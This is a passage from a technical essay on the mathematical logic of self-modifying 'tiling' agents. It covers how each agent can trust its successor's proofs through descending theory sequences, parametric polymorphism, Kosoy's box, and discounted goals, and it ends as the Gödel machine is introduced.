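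Because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ restricted to Π1 statements. As the boiler example showed, a theory only needs to be consistent for the Π1 statements it proves to be true, and PA can prove this.

This is enough for an agent whose goal is that nobody ever destroys the world, provided that a bounded calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time. The successor performs an act b only if Tₙ₊₁ proves "if the agent performs b, the world is never destroyed". Whether the agent performs b is a checkable fact, so the sentence is Π1. The parent can therefore infer that any act its successor chooses is acceptable, without knowing which act that will be. The successor can infer the same about its own successor, and so on indefinitely.

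Procrastination does no harm here. Each agent may leave the protection of the world to the next, and the goal is still met if no disaster ever happens. If a disaster did happen, T₀ could prove it by calculation, which would contradict T₀'s proof that building the successor was safe. Since T₀ is consistent, no such disaster can happen.

Later agents in the line use weaker theories. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot do. An agent with T₀ would build one with T₁ because it cannot license another agent with T₀. If being weaker than another theory counted against T₁, it would also count against T₀, since T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent is stronger still.

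The loss of strength is also small. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, which is roughly how far into the infinite ordinals the theory can carry out induction. This ordinal never rises along the sequence and cannot fall infinitely often, so from some point on every agent's theory has the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA. A remark in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* supports this, because the most common version of the measure does not change when a theory gains true statements about numbers. An agent at the bottom of the ladder of soundness schemas, by contrast, may be unable to follow an argument about hydras that its ancestor relied on.

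### What PA cannot prove about the line

Logicians knew of such sequences long before anyone applied them to agents. Gaifman asked whether there could be a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay each found that there could. As Łełyk and Walsh state the theorem, the theories can all be sound and contain PA, but PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, which is the same limit that blocked the naive sequence.

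The Löb argument against the naive sequence also proves this limit, because it relies only on PA being able to prove that every theory on the list contains PA and proves the next one consistent.

An agent with T₀ can prove, by a finite check, that its billionth descendant will be able to license a successor for a safety goal. It can do the same for any other descendant it can name, but PA does not prove the statement for all descendants at once. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence, this gap led to a false belief, because T–0 proves that the trust ends after some finite number of generations. T₀ does not settle whether the trust ends, and a safety goal does not require an answer.

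Sequences of this kind can look contrived. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* observes that every known endless descent relied on self-reference or similar tricks, while the theories mathematicians actually use seem to be ordered without any such descent. *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set* (2026) offers "increasingly cautious" presentations of ZFC as a counterexample. They all give the same axioms, although ZFC cannot prove this, and they strictly descend in consistency strength. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (2026) proves that no such descent occurs within a certain restricted class of theories.

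The cautious presentations do not by themselves give a line of agents. An agent has to prove outright that its successor's theory is consistent, whereas descending in consistency strength means only that each theory's consistency implies the next's, and not the reverse. An agent's axioms do not need to be natural. A designer who believes the axioms of PA and the consistency of ZFC has good reason to believe every Tₙ, however odd its definition.

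### From safety to completion

Completion goals need more than consistency. A 1-consistent theory has no false Σ1 theorems, and therefore no false *Π2* theorems either. A Π2 statement has the form "for every m there is an n such that a checkable fact holds". Suppose a 1-consistent theory proves that every letter eventually gets an answer. Then it also proves that the twelfth letter eventually gets one. This is a Σ1 statement, so it is true, and the same goes for every other letter. Trust in a successor's 1-consistency therefore covers standing duties as well as single tasks.

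In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the 1-consistency of the next. They used two theories weaker than PA, elementary arithmetic (EA) and IΣ2, which allows more induction than EA. Their nth theory is EA plus a sentence stating that some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and that adding 1-consistency statements to EA p − n times in succession yields a 1-consistent theory.

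The number p works as a countdown. For any n, EA can prove that p is larger than n by checking that every Σ1 sentence with an IΣ2 proof coded by a number up to n is true. The nth theory therefore has at least one step of the countdown left, which it uses to prove that the next theory, with one step fewer, is 1-consistent. But IΣ2 has no false Σ1 theorems, so no ordinary number fits the description of p, and every theory on the list wrongly proves that such a number exists. This false theorem is Σ2, one level above the statements about which the theories trust one another.

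A sequence at this level can also be sound. Łełyk and Walsh extended Visser's method to every level of consistency. For 1-consistency, a program can list the theories, and if the starting theory is sound, each one extends it with only a true statement. To see the idea in the format of Fallenstein's sequence, let χ(n) be the statement "if n codes a ZFC proof of a Σ1 sentence, that sentence is true". Let Uₙ be PA plus the axiom "if χ(n), then Uₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent".

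Assume ZFC is 1-consistent. Then χ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each instance by finding a witness for the Σ1 sentence. So each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. It remains to show that the theories are sound.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC proves a false Σ1 sentence. Let N be the smallest code of such a proof.
2. Then χ(N) is false, so the extra axiom of the theory numbered N is true, and that theory is sound. This makes the extra axiom of the theory before it true as well. Working back one theory at a time, ZFC concludes that U₀ is sound.
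3. ZFC has therefore proved that if U₀ is not 1-consistent, then ZFC is.
4. Leave ZFC, and suppose that U₀ proves a false Σ1 sentence σ. Add "σ is false" to ZFC as an axiom. The enlarged theory is consistent, because ZFC is 1-consistent and so does not prove σ.
5. The enlarged theory can check that U₀ proves σ, so by step 3 it proves that ZFC is 1-consistent. It follows that ZFC does not prove σ, and that adding "σ is false" to ZFC causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has now proved its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.
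6. So U₀ is 1-consistent. It proves that U₁ is 1-consistent, which is a Π2 statement and therefore true. The same applies to every later theory. Every extra axiom is then true, so all the theories are sound.

The natural way to extend trust to Σ2 statements is to replace χ(n) with "if n codes a ZFC proof of a Σ2 sentence, that sentence is true". The theories are still sound if ZFC is, but each must prove its condition before it can use its trust. PA can prove any true Σ1 sentence by finding an example, but it cannot prove every true Σ2 sentence, because an example of a Σ2 sentence is a number for which infinitely many further facts must hold. So for some n, the agent cannot show that its trust applies. No other condition would help, because Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out every computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

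### Lists that no program can follow

Giving up computability moves the boundary, but not in a way that agents can use. The pattern that Łełyk and Walsh found for 2-consistency continues at every higher level m. If a formula lists the axioms of each theory directly, a Π formula of level m−1 can define an infinite sequence of m-consistent theories in which each proves the m-consistency of the next, but a Σ formula of level m−1 cannot. If the formula instead picks out a program for each theory, the dividing line is one level higher, between Π and Σ formulas of level m.

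These results depend on what it means to trust "the next theory". On a computable list, Tₙ can calculate which theory comes next. On other lists, Tₙ may have only a description of it, such as "whichever theory the formula assigns to n+1". The positive results concern trust in whichever theory fits the description. Łełyk and Walsh also considered a stricter requirement, that Tₙ prove the m-consistency of the particular program that comes next. If m is at least 2 and each theory can prove that the list has a next entry, no Σ formula of level m can define a list that meets this requirement.

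An agent needs the stricter kind of trust, because it has to install a particular program in its successor. Łełyk and Walsh's basic construction shows where the description of a theory and a program for it can differ. Each of its theories turns out to consist of the starting theory and a single sentence, which states that the theory the formula describes as number n+1 is m-consistent. A program could easily write out this sentence for every n, but the description also contains a condition like χ(n). For m = 2, the condition concerns the truth of Σ2 sentences, and if it failed, the description would define a different theory.

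The condition never fails, but the parent cannot always prove this. It can print its successor's axioms and still be unable to prove that they are the ones its trust refers to. This must happen at some point in the line. The printed list is computable and its theories are 2-consistent, so by Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem some theory on it does not prove that the next one is 2-consistent.

A single theory can even trust itself to some extent if its axioms don't have to be listable by a program. In *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) give an example that they credit in essence to Niebergall. For a chosen level m, Theory A adds every true Πm sentence to a weak theory of arithmetic. Theory B adds to the same weak theory only the statement that all Πm theorems of A are true. Theory C consists of the theorems that A and B share.

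B proves that every Πm theorem of A is true, because B has this as an extra axiom. A proves the same about B, because "every Πm theorem of B is true" is itself a true Πm sentence and therefore an axiom of A. The theorems of C are the sentences that both A and B prove, so both also prove that every Πm theorem of C is true. So C is sound and proves that its own Πm theorems are true.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because its proof assumes that a program can list the axioms. But Suzuki and Yokoyama prove that if a theory is defined by a Σ formula of some level and is right about Π sentences of that level, it cannot prove that it is right about them. C has a definition of level m+1, so its trust in itself stops at level m. An agent could not reason with C anyway, because to recognise the axioms of A it would have to tell which Π1 sentences are true, and no program can do this.

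### Which goals an endless line can carry

The existence results can be sorted by what each theory proves about the next. All the lists in the table are computable.

| What each theory proves about the next | Can all the theories be sound? | Goals that this trust covers |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes | Safety goals, and tasks with a deadline that the agent can check |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes | Also tasks with no deadline, and standing duties such as answering every letter |
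| It is 2-consistent | No | Also lasting changes, such as mending a roof for good |
| Everything it proves is true | No | Any goal that the theory's language can express |

An agent on a sound list can still work towards a lasting repair if it commits to a date. "From some day onward the roof never leaks" is Σ2, but "the roof never leaks after day 1,000" is Π1. The parent can give its successor this narrower goal and trust it completely with it. The successor then cannot choose to wait for a better repair that would be finished on day 2,000. The parent also has not handed on its original goal, since the successor's goal is slightly different.

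The table suggests that a line of agents with sound theories can trust their successors enough to achieve a completion goal, such as pressing the button. But trust that is possible in principle helps only if the agents can find the proofs.

### The button with a search limit

In the original button story, an agent presses if no proof exists that a later agent will press. No finite search can establish that such a proof doesn't exist, which is why "a later agent presses" was Σ2. A real agent has to stop searching at some point. The following example does not appear to be in any published paper, but it needs only the sequence Uₙ and a small change to the proof of the procrastination theorem.

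Agent i uses the theory Uᵢ and examines every proof in it with a code number up to a search limit f(i). If one of these proofs shows that a later agent presses the button, agent i waits. Otherwise it presses. The limit f can grow very fast, but PA must prove that a program computes f(i) for every i, so that PA also proves that every agent's search ends.

1. Uᵢ proves that agent i+1 either presses or finds a proof in Uᵢ₊₁ that an agent after i+1 presses.
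2. Whether a given agent presses is now a checkable fact, so "an agent after i+1 presses" is a Σ1 statement. Uᵢ proves that Uᵢ₊₁ is 1-consistent, so it proves that if Uᵢ₊₁ proves this statement, the statement is true.
3. In either case, some agent after i presses. So Uᵢ proves "some agent after i presses".
4. Uᵢ is sound, so this is true. It holds for every i, and therefore infinitely many agents press, or would press if the button reached them untouched.
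5. An agent that presses has found no proof within its limit. By step 3, its theory does contain such a proof. The proof's code number must therefore be larger than the limit.

One of the agents presses the button, and every agent that waited before then was right to expect this. The result depends on the agents pressing the button when their search fails. If they waited in that case too, running out of time would leave the button unpressed.

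The requirement on f matters in step 1. If Uᵢ could not prove that the next agent's search ends, it could not rule out a third possibility, that agent i+1 searches forever without pressing or finding a proof.

To prove that a later agent presses, agent i first has to establish χ(i). If i does not code a ZFC proof of a Σ1 sentence, a routine check is enough and the rest of the argument in steps 1 to 3 is short, so with a reasonably generous limit the agent finds its proof and waits. An agent therefore runs out of time and presses only if its number codes a ZFC proof of a Σ1 sentence and Uᵢ has no sufficiently short proof that the sentence is true. This can happen because ZFC has short proofs that some extremely long computations halt, while a weaker theory may need far longer proofs of the same facts.

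In the unsound sequence, an agent that uses T–n only has to check that n does not code a contradiction in ZF, which is routine for every n. With a generous limit, every agent finds its proof and waits, so nobody presses. In the sound sequence, somebody presses only because some of the conditions are hard to check.

No other choice of sound theories avoids this. Take any computable list of sound theories containing PA in which each proves the 1-consistency of the next. Suppose every agent could find the proof that its successor's theory is 1-consistent within some limit of the same kind as f. By adding steps 1 to 3, it could then prove, within a somewhat larger limit, that a later agent presses. If the agents in the story used this larger limit, they would all wait, which contradicts step 4. So whatever limit of this kind we choose, infinitely many agents fail to establish trust in their successors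 within it.

This affects agents that have good reasons to build successors, as well as those that put things off. An agent might design a better successor but be unable to show in time that the successor's theory is trustworthy about completion goals. If it kept searching, it would eventually find the proof. But PA does not prove that every search along the line ends, so the agent's ancestors could not use PA to show that their descendants would never get stuck. Safety goals do not have this problem, because every agent in Fallenstein's sequence can establish its trust by a routine check.

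### How much this costs

If the goal is only that somebody presses the button, the search-limit scheme seems to succeed. The agents' beliefs are all true, their trust covers every statement that matters to the goal, and they achieve the goal. The general claim still holds, because Uᵢ does not prove the soundness schema for Σ2 formulas, but those formulas are irrelevant to this goal. They matter for a goal such as mending a roof permanently, for which no computable sound list gives the agents the trust they would need.

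The button may also be pressed very late. The designers could choose a limit high enough for each of the first million agents to find its proof, and all of those agents would then wait. The goal allows this, and agents would prefer the button pressed sooner only if their goal penalised delay.

The finite ladder handles the button similarly. An agent with T+7 can justify waiting because it trusts T+6, but an agent at the bottom has no lower theory to trust, so it lacks the usual argument for waiting and presses. On the endless sound list, a proof that waiting would be fine does exist, but it is too long for the agent that presses to find. The ladder also fixes in advance how many times agents can rely on this kind of trust. On the endless list, agents after the one that ran out of time can use their trust again, and there is no last agent that can license a successor.

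The forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the difference with a story about a mathematician who proves a theorem by citing her advisor's proof, which cites the advisor's own advisor, and so on through infinitely many people, none of whom has proved the theorem directly. The post argues that this cannot happen with a sound proof system, because each advisor would need a weaker system than the student, and the line would have to end. That is true of the finite ladder, but the theories in a sound descending sequence keep getting weaker without end.

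Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence is nearly a real example of the story, since every theory in it relies on the next to prove that ZF is inconsistent. In a sound sequence, no false theorem can spread this way, so agents can't cite their successors' proofs that somebody will press the button unless one of them eventually presses it.

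## Parametric polymorphism: one theory with an unknown finite horizon

On a descending sequence, every agent has to give its successor a different theory. This is awkward for an agent that only wants to fix a bug or carry on unchanged for another day, and Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time. In 2012 Fallenstein proposed a sound theory that an agent can pass on unchanged indefinitely. The theory has one extra symbol, κ, which stands for a number the agent does not know. The agent must show that its actions are safe for the next κ days. Since it can't prove any upper limit on κ, its actions have to be safe for any number of days.

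The scheme is called *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for code that works the same way whatever type of data it receives. Here, a proof has to work whatever number κ is.

### The axiom and why it is sound

The theory, Tκ, consists of PA in a language with the extra symbol κ and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if κ is above 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ replaced by κ−1". The diagonal lemma allows the axioms to refer to their own theory.

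Suppose Tκ proves that the boiler stays safe for the next κ days. An agent that knows this proof exists can conclude that, if κ is above 0, the boiler stays safe for the next κ−1 days. If the proved statement φ doesn't mention κ, the agent concludes "if κ is above 0, then φ".

Tκ is sound in the sense that all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, whichever ordinary number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number.

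1. Let κ stand for 0. The extra axioms say nothing, because their condition fails, and the other axioms are those of PA.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ stands for n. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem of Tκ is also true when κ stands for n.
3. Now let κ stand for n+1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ. By step 2, φ is true when κ stands for n. Since κ−1 is now n, this is exactly what the extra axiom for φ states, so that axiom is true.

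Adding an axiom that fixes κ at 15 does not make the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Since κ is then above 0, the new theory proves "if Tκ proves φ, then φ" for every φ without κ. Löb's theorem would make the new theory inconsistent if it proved this about its own proofs, but the principle covers only proofs in Tκ, which lacks the new axiom and leaves open that κ is 0. Tκ itself cannot prove that κ is above 0, because all its axioms are true when κ is 0.

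For the same reason, Tκ proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. In any structure that satisfies PA, we can let κ stand for 0, and all the axioms of Tκ then hold. A theorem that doesn't mention κ is therefore true in every such structure, so PA already proves it. Tκ proves more about arithmetic only when we add assumptions about κ. Adding the axiom "κ is 1" gives the same arithmetical theorems as PA+1 on the ladder of theories, adding "κ is 2" gives those of PA+2, and so on. For example, Tκ proves that the player wins every hydra game if κ is above 0, but it can't prove this without that assumption.

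### How an agent approves its own copy

Suppose an agent performs an act only if Tκ proves that the act keeps the boiler safe for the next κ days, counting today. If it finds no such proof, it switches the boiler off, which is safe. The agent considers building a successor with the same theory, goal and rule to take over tomorrow.

1. If κ is 0, there are no days to cover.
2. If κ is above 0, the parent first checks directly that the boiler stays safe today while it builds the successor.
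3. It reads the successor's program and proves that tomorrow the successor will either switch the boiler off or perform an act that Tκ proves safe for κ days from tomorrow.
4. By the trust axiom, any such act is safe for κ−1 days from tomorrow.
5. Today and the κ−1 days from tomorrow make κ days from today. So Tκ proves that building the successor keeps the boiler safe for the next κ days, and the parent may build it.

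The trust axiom takes away one day, but one day has passed by the time the successor acts. If κ is 10, the parent has to cover days 1 to 10 and the successor days 2 to 11. The parent relies on the successor only for days 2 to 10, so the lost day does not matter.

The successor can use the same argument to build its own successor, and the theory never changes. The boiler is also safe permanently, because what Tκ proves is true for every value of κ, so the boiler stays safe for n days, for every n.

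Step 4 has to cover every act the successor might choose, including acts the parent cannot name. Fallenstein's first version of the axiom could not express this because it covered only statements without free variables. The corrected version allows a variable for the successor's choice. Fallenstein's toy agent stops after examining a fixed, astronomically large number of theorems, but the proof that it can trust its own copy is short and comes early in the list. An agent on a sound descending sequence, by contrast, may fail to prove in time that it can trust its successor with a completion goal.

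Tκ also handles safety goals that Fallenstein's sound descending sequence can't, since trust in that sequence covers only Π1 statements. One such goal is never to publish a false statement of arithmetic that has at most ten quantifiers ("for all" or "for some"). This goal isn't Π1, because no program can detect every failure. The five steps still work, because the axioms of Tκ apply to formulas of any complexity. The steps require only that events up to each day determine whether the agents have failed so far, even if nobody can find out.

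Later agents can also still use stronger arithmetic. Suppose a plan for the boiler is safe only because every hydra game ends. If κ is above 0, Tκ proves that the plan is safe for κ days, and if κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If the proof of a plan's safety needs PA+6, Tκ can prove safety when κ is above 5, and the agent can check the first five days by calculation if it has the computing power. Every descendant can use the same method.

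### The button

Now let the goal G be that somebody presses a button on some day, with pressing it today as the fallback. The following check does not appear to be in any published account of the scheme, but it needs only the trust axiom. An agent may wait only if Tκ proves that waiting leads to G.

If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof in Tκ that waiting leads to G. G does not mention κ, so the trust axiom gives only "if κ is above 0, then G". The rule requires G unconditionally, and the agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button at once.

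A cleverer proof would not help. If Tκ proved that waiting leads to G, every agent in the line could find the same proof, and all of them would wait. G would then be false, which is impossible because Tκ is sound.

Weakening the rule fails too. Suppose an agent may wait if Tκ proves "if κ is above 0, then G". Its successor may then wait on a proof of that weaker statement. When the parent applies the trust axiom, κ becomes κ−1, so the parent obtains "if κ−1 is above 0, then G", which means "if κ is above 1, then G". This does not meet the rule. Likewise, if the rule's condition is "κ is above 5", the parent obtains only "κ is above 6". The designers could give each successor a rule with a lower number than its parent's, but those numbers would run out, just as the rungs of the ladder do.

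We could also try to fit the goal to the scheme by asking that somebody press the button within the next κ days whenever κ is above 0. The proof must cover every value of κ, including 1, and when κ is 1, only today counts. So the agent again has to press at once.

The agent achieves its goal and believes nothing false. Fallenstein and Soares ask that any solution to the Löbian obstacle not bring back the procrastination paradox, and Tκ does not. But an agent with ordinary ZFC also presses the button at once, because it cannot license a successor at all. So for completion goals, Tκ gives an agent no more freedom to delegate than the theories it was meant to improve on.

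The difference matters when the agent can't do the job itself. Suppose the button is behind a locked door and only a more capable successor could work out how to open it. The agent can approve that successor if it can predict in detail how the successor will reach the button, but then it has already solved the problem. If it knows only that the successor will look for a provably good plan, its proof still depends on κ being above 0, so it can't hand over the task.

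A deadline removes the difficulty. "Somebody presses the button by day 1,000" is a safety goal, because it means that the button is never unpressed at the end of day 1,000 or any later day. An agent on day 3 can license a successor for this goal, and the line of agents can put off pressing the button only until day 1,000. Agents can also pass on the duty to answer every letter within a week, but not the duty to answer every letter eventually. The designers must choose the deadline in advance, and if they choose one too early, the agents may never find an act they can prove acceptable.

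### What the agent cannot believe

The agent's designers trust Tκ only because its theorems hold for every value of κ. The agent can't reason this way, because adding the axiom "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true for every value of κ" for each formula φ would make the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The agent has to treat κ as one particular unknown number.

The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, its proof requirement covers no days. Beyond the κth day, it has no guarantee that its descendants' theory is consistent, but this doesn't affect its choices because the goal in its decision rule covers only κ days. In their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff doubt that this is a sensible state of mind for an agent.

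They also remark that the agent may not trust an identical theorem prover outside itself. Suppose an agent with Tκ finds a machine that searches for proofs in Tκ, and the machine reports a proof that a bridge will hold. The agent can conclude only that the bridge will hold if κ is above 0. If the machine reports that the bridge is safe for the next κ days, the agent can count on only κ−1 of them. Losing a day does no harm when the agent trusts a successor that starts tomorrow, but the machine answers today. If the machine had relied on a report from a second machine, which relied on a third, the agent would lose three days.

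If the machine prints a short enough proof, the agent can avoid this by checking it. Otherwise the agent has to discount the conclusions of a prover that reasons exactly as it does. This is in tension with the naturalistic principle, because the agent can rely fully on a copy of itself only when the copy's place in time makes up for the lost day.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

The logician Dan Willard instead built theories that prove their own consistency without any condition. Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic. Their basic operations are subtraction and division, which make numbers smaller. The theories can still express "x times y equals z", but they cannot prove that every x and y have a product.

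How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. In a 2001 paper, Willard showed that a theory can prove that any two numbers have a sum and still prove its own consistency for certain restricted kinds of proof, roughly those without intermediate lemmas. It must give up the claim that any two numbers have a product. For ordinary proofs, it must give up the same claim about sums. Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, found that it must give up even the claim that every number has a next number, provided it contains the usual laws of addition and multiplication for the results that do exist.

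These losses severely limit what an agent can prove. If its theory cannot prove that every number has a square, it cannot prove that a program taking n² steps on input n always finishes. An agent that counts days may be unable to prove that every day has a next day, although it has to reason about an endless sequence of successors.

Proving consistency is also less useful in Willard's theories than in PA. PA can infer from a theory's consistency that its Π1 theorems are true, but the inference relies on the negation of any false Π1 theorem having a proof, coded as a number. That number may be far larger than any in the original calculation, and Willard's theories cannot generally show that such large numbers exist. They also do not prove the full soundness schema for themselves, although they prove a weaker approximation to it. Their theorems can all be true, but unlike Tκ, which keeps all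 of PA, they give up much of the arithmetic an agent would need to reason about its successors' programs.

### Asking a box about κ

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, adapted Fallenstein's scheme to a formal measure of intelligence. Kosoy wanted agents to prove useful bounds on expected utility, which is difficult if utility depends only on the next κ days and the agent knows nothing about κ. The new version therefore allows any goal G, which need not be divided into days. It also gives each agent a black box for queries such as "is κ above n?". The box always returns "yes", but the agent believes that its answers are true of some finite κ.

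An agent may now perform an act if, for some n, Tκ proves "if κ is above n, the act leads to G" and the box has confirmed that κ is above n. The agent treats the answer as a fact without proving it. This settles the leftover condition that blocked the agent in the button example. The parent can prove that, if κ is above 0, building the successor leads to G. It queries the box on whether κ is above 0, gets the answer yes, and builds the successor.

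G can involve κ even if it looks like a plain statement about a button, because it may depend on what later agents do, which depends on the box's answers. The trust axiom would then turn the successor's theorem about κ into one about κ−1, so the parent would learn about the wrong box. Kosoy therefore has the successor reason as though the box answered questions about κ+1. When the parent applies the axiom, κ+1 becomes κ, and the two agents' conclusions match.

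The box brings back the procrastination paradox. Each agent has a proof that waiting leads to a press if κ is above some number, and the box always confirms that it is, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button. The agents falsely believe that κ is finite, so they expect the box to eventually answer no, and an agent that got this answer would have to fall back on pressing. This false belief has the same effect as the theorem that ZF is inconsistent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unsound sequence. Kosoy noted the similarity, and considered it an advantage that the new scheme did not depend on an arbitrary choice of unprovable statement.

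In the discussion that followed, Kosoy agreed that the agents would procrastinate, and proposed restricting the goals to those for which any failing sequence of acts has a finite part that already guarantees the failure. In Kosoy's example, the agents take turns to output numbers, and agent m is supposed to output m²+1. The goal is that they all do so, or that the first one to depart from the pattern outputs 0. Any failure happens at a definite turn, and an agent that can't find a proof can always output 0 safely.

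With this restriction, the false belief about the box does no harm. Suppose the agents did fail by some turn. They had asked the box only finitely many questions by then, so some finite κ is large enough both to make all the answers true and to meet the condition of the theorem that justified their first action. With that κ, the agents would have acted and failed in the same way. But the theorem is true for every finite κ that meets its condition, so the failure cannot happen.

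The goal "somebody presses the button on some day" doesn't qualify for this treatment, because after any finite number of days without a press, somebody might still press it later. The goals that do qualify are essentially those that Fallenstein's original scheme can already divide into days, but in Kosoy's version the designers don't have to divide them up. Kosoy didn't regard the restriction as a severe problem, and described the equivalent condition for utility functions, a form of continuity called semicontinuity.

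### Infinite values of κ

Kosoy's agents think κ is finite, so they wrongly believe that the line of trust will end. In May 2014 Kosoy tried to correct this by letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal. Under the new trust axiom, if the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ replaced by any smaller ordinal. An agent that could verify that κ is at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, would know that the line goes on forever. If κ was at least ω+1, the agent would also know that its successor would know this. For the agent to know that all its descendants would know this, κ would have to be at least 2ω, which comes after ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on.

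An early objection was that any strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, so the line of agents must end too. Kosoy answered that the agents do not use up an ordinal as they go. After m generations, an agent reasons as though the box answered questions about an ordinal m steps further on, and this shift offsets what the trust axiom takes away.

The version with ordinals fails for a different reason, which Kosoy later acknowledged in a note on the proposal. The parent has to lower κ by exactly one step, so that the successor's extra step restores it. If κ is 7, the parent can use 6, and adding one gives 7 again. But no ordinal comes immediately before ω, because every smaller ordinal is finite and adding one to it gives another finite number. The parent can't prove that κ isn't an ordinal like ω, so its proof that it can trust its successor fails. The version with finite κ is unaffected.

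Even a corrected version would not have widened the class of goals, because Kosoy's admission about the button applied to both versions. Fallenstein was working on another way to combine ordinals with parametric polymorphism, which does allow a new kind of goal, a task that the agents must finish eventually but whose deadline they need not set at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has an ordinal and must give its successor a smaller one. As on the ladder of theories, starting at ω+5 lets the agents put off choosing a finite number for five generations, and that number then sets the deadline. The agents can keep the same theory throughout, but each must give its successor a slightly stricter version of the goal.

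## Discounted goals and the price of delay

A deadline lets a line of agents hand a task from one to the next without postponing it forever, but somebody has to choose the date in advance, which a penalty for delay makes unnecessary. If a job is worth less done tomorrow than today, an agent that puts it off for no reason takes the worse option, and a suitable decision rule will forbid that. Fallenstein and Soares combined such a penalty with proofs.

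### The suggester and the verifier

The agent, as before, takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback policy. Otherwise it follows that policy. An untrusted part, the *suggester*, proposes actions and proofs, and the *verifier* checks the proofs.

The agent needs only a definition of expected utility that proofs can refer to. It never has to calculate an expected utility, because a proof can show that one act is at least as good as another without finding the value of either.

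To license a successor with the same architecture, the agent must trust the successor's proofs and compare the two fallback policies. That comparison is about the outside world and must allow for the chance that somebody tampers with the successor before it can act.

### One half per step

Suppose each step of delay halves the value of a payment. A button pays once, when somebody presses it, and pays at most 1. The agent's fallback is to press it now for 0.3.

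A better successor could press the button at the next step for 1, which is worth 0.5 today. That is more than 0.3, so the agent can license this successor without knowing whether it will press the button or find something provably as good. The agent refuses to build a successor that can guarantee only 0.3 at the next step, such as an exact copy of itself, because that is worth only 0.15 today.

In the original button story, waiting for a copy to press was as good as pressing, so the agents could keep passing the task on without loss. Here a press loses half its value with each step of delay. To justify waiting, an agent that could get 0.3 now needs at least 0.6 one step later or 1.2 two steps later, and the button is never worth 1.2. The line of agents can therefore postpone the press by one step at most. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of one half, it can wait for up to 11 steps, and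 with a factor of 0.99, up to 119. The discount therefore sets a deadline, which depends on the discount factor and on what the agent can get now.

The upper limit on rewards matters as much as the discount. If the reward tripled at every step without limit, waiting one more step would always look 1.5 times as good as pressing now, so nobody would ever press. Fallenstein and Soares rule this out by keeping the utility at each step between 0 and 1.

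If the fallback is to do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0, the rule allows the agent to wait for ever, because waiting is at least as good as the fallback. This affects the agent whose button is behind a locked door that only a more capable successor could open. An agent with Fallenstein's theory Tκ could not hand over this task. The discounting agent can, because no outcome is worse than 0, but for the same reason its proof guarantees no more than a value of 0. To guarantee a value of 0.4 today, it would have to prove that the successor will achieve something worth 0.8 at the next step, and it may not know how the successor will open the door.

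### Why consistency is enough

In general, a goal may assign utility at every step. Each step has a weight, and the weights add up to a finite total. The suggester must prove that the weighted sum of utilities after its proposed act is at least the sum after the fallback. This compares two infinite sums, but Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it as a statement about finite ones.

Let A(T) be the act's weighted utility up to step T, and let R(T) be the total weight of all later steps. Given what happens up to step T, the act could be worth at most A(T) + R(T). Let F(T′) be the fallback's weighted utility up to step T′, which is the least the fallback could be worth. The required comparison is equivalent to the statement "for all T and T′, A(T) + R(T) is at least F(T′)".

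If the act really is at least as good as the fallback, its estimate never falls below the fallback's. If the act is worse, its estimate eventually does, because both estimates approach the true sums as T and T′ grow. With a discount of one half, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and R(T) is 1/2^T. If the agent waits one step for a reward of 0.3, the estimate for waiting is 0.65 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.275 after step 3, which is below the 0.3 it could have now. If nobody ever presses the button, the estimate falls below 0.3 sooner, reaching 0.25 after step 2.

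Every false comparison therefore has a finite refutation, which makes the comparison a Π1 statement. This requires a program to be able to calculate the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights exactly. Later agents' proof searches must also end, because the utilities depend on what those agents do.

An agent on Fallenstein's sound descending sequence can trust its successor about Π1 statements, so it can pass on a discounted goal indefinitely. The successor has to use the weights that remain on its parent's list. If the discount factor is constant, restarting the list from the first weight gives the same ranking of acts, because it multiplies every remaining weight by the same number. If the weights are irregular, a successor that restarts the list might rank two acts differently from its parent.

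Discounting even makes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unsound theories safe for this purpose. With an undated goal, an agent that uses T–0 could leave the button to be pressed when a search for a contradiction in ZF succeeds. But T–0 proves, correctly, that the search will not succeed during the first ten steps. With a discount of one half, a later press is worth less than 0.001 today, so the agent presses the button itself.

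### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The program's axioms cover its hardware, its own code, its utility function and any information it has about its environment. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than keeping the current program. Utility is typically the expected undiscounted sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

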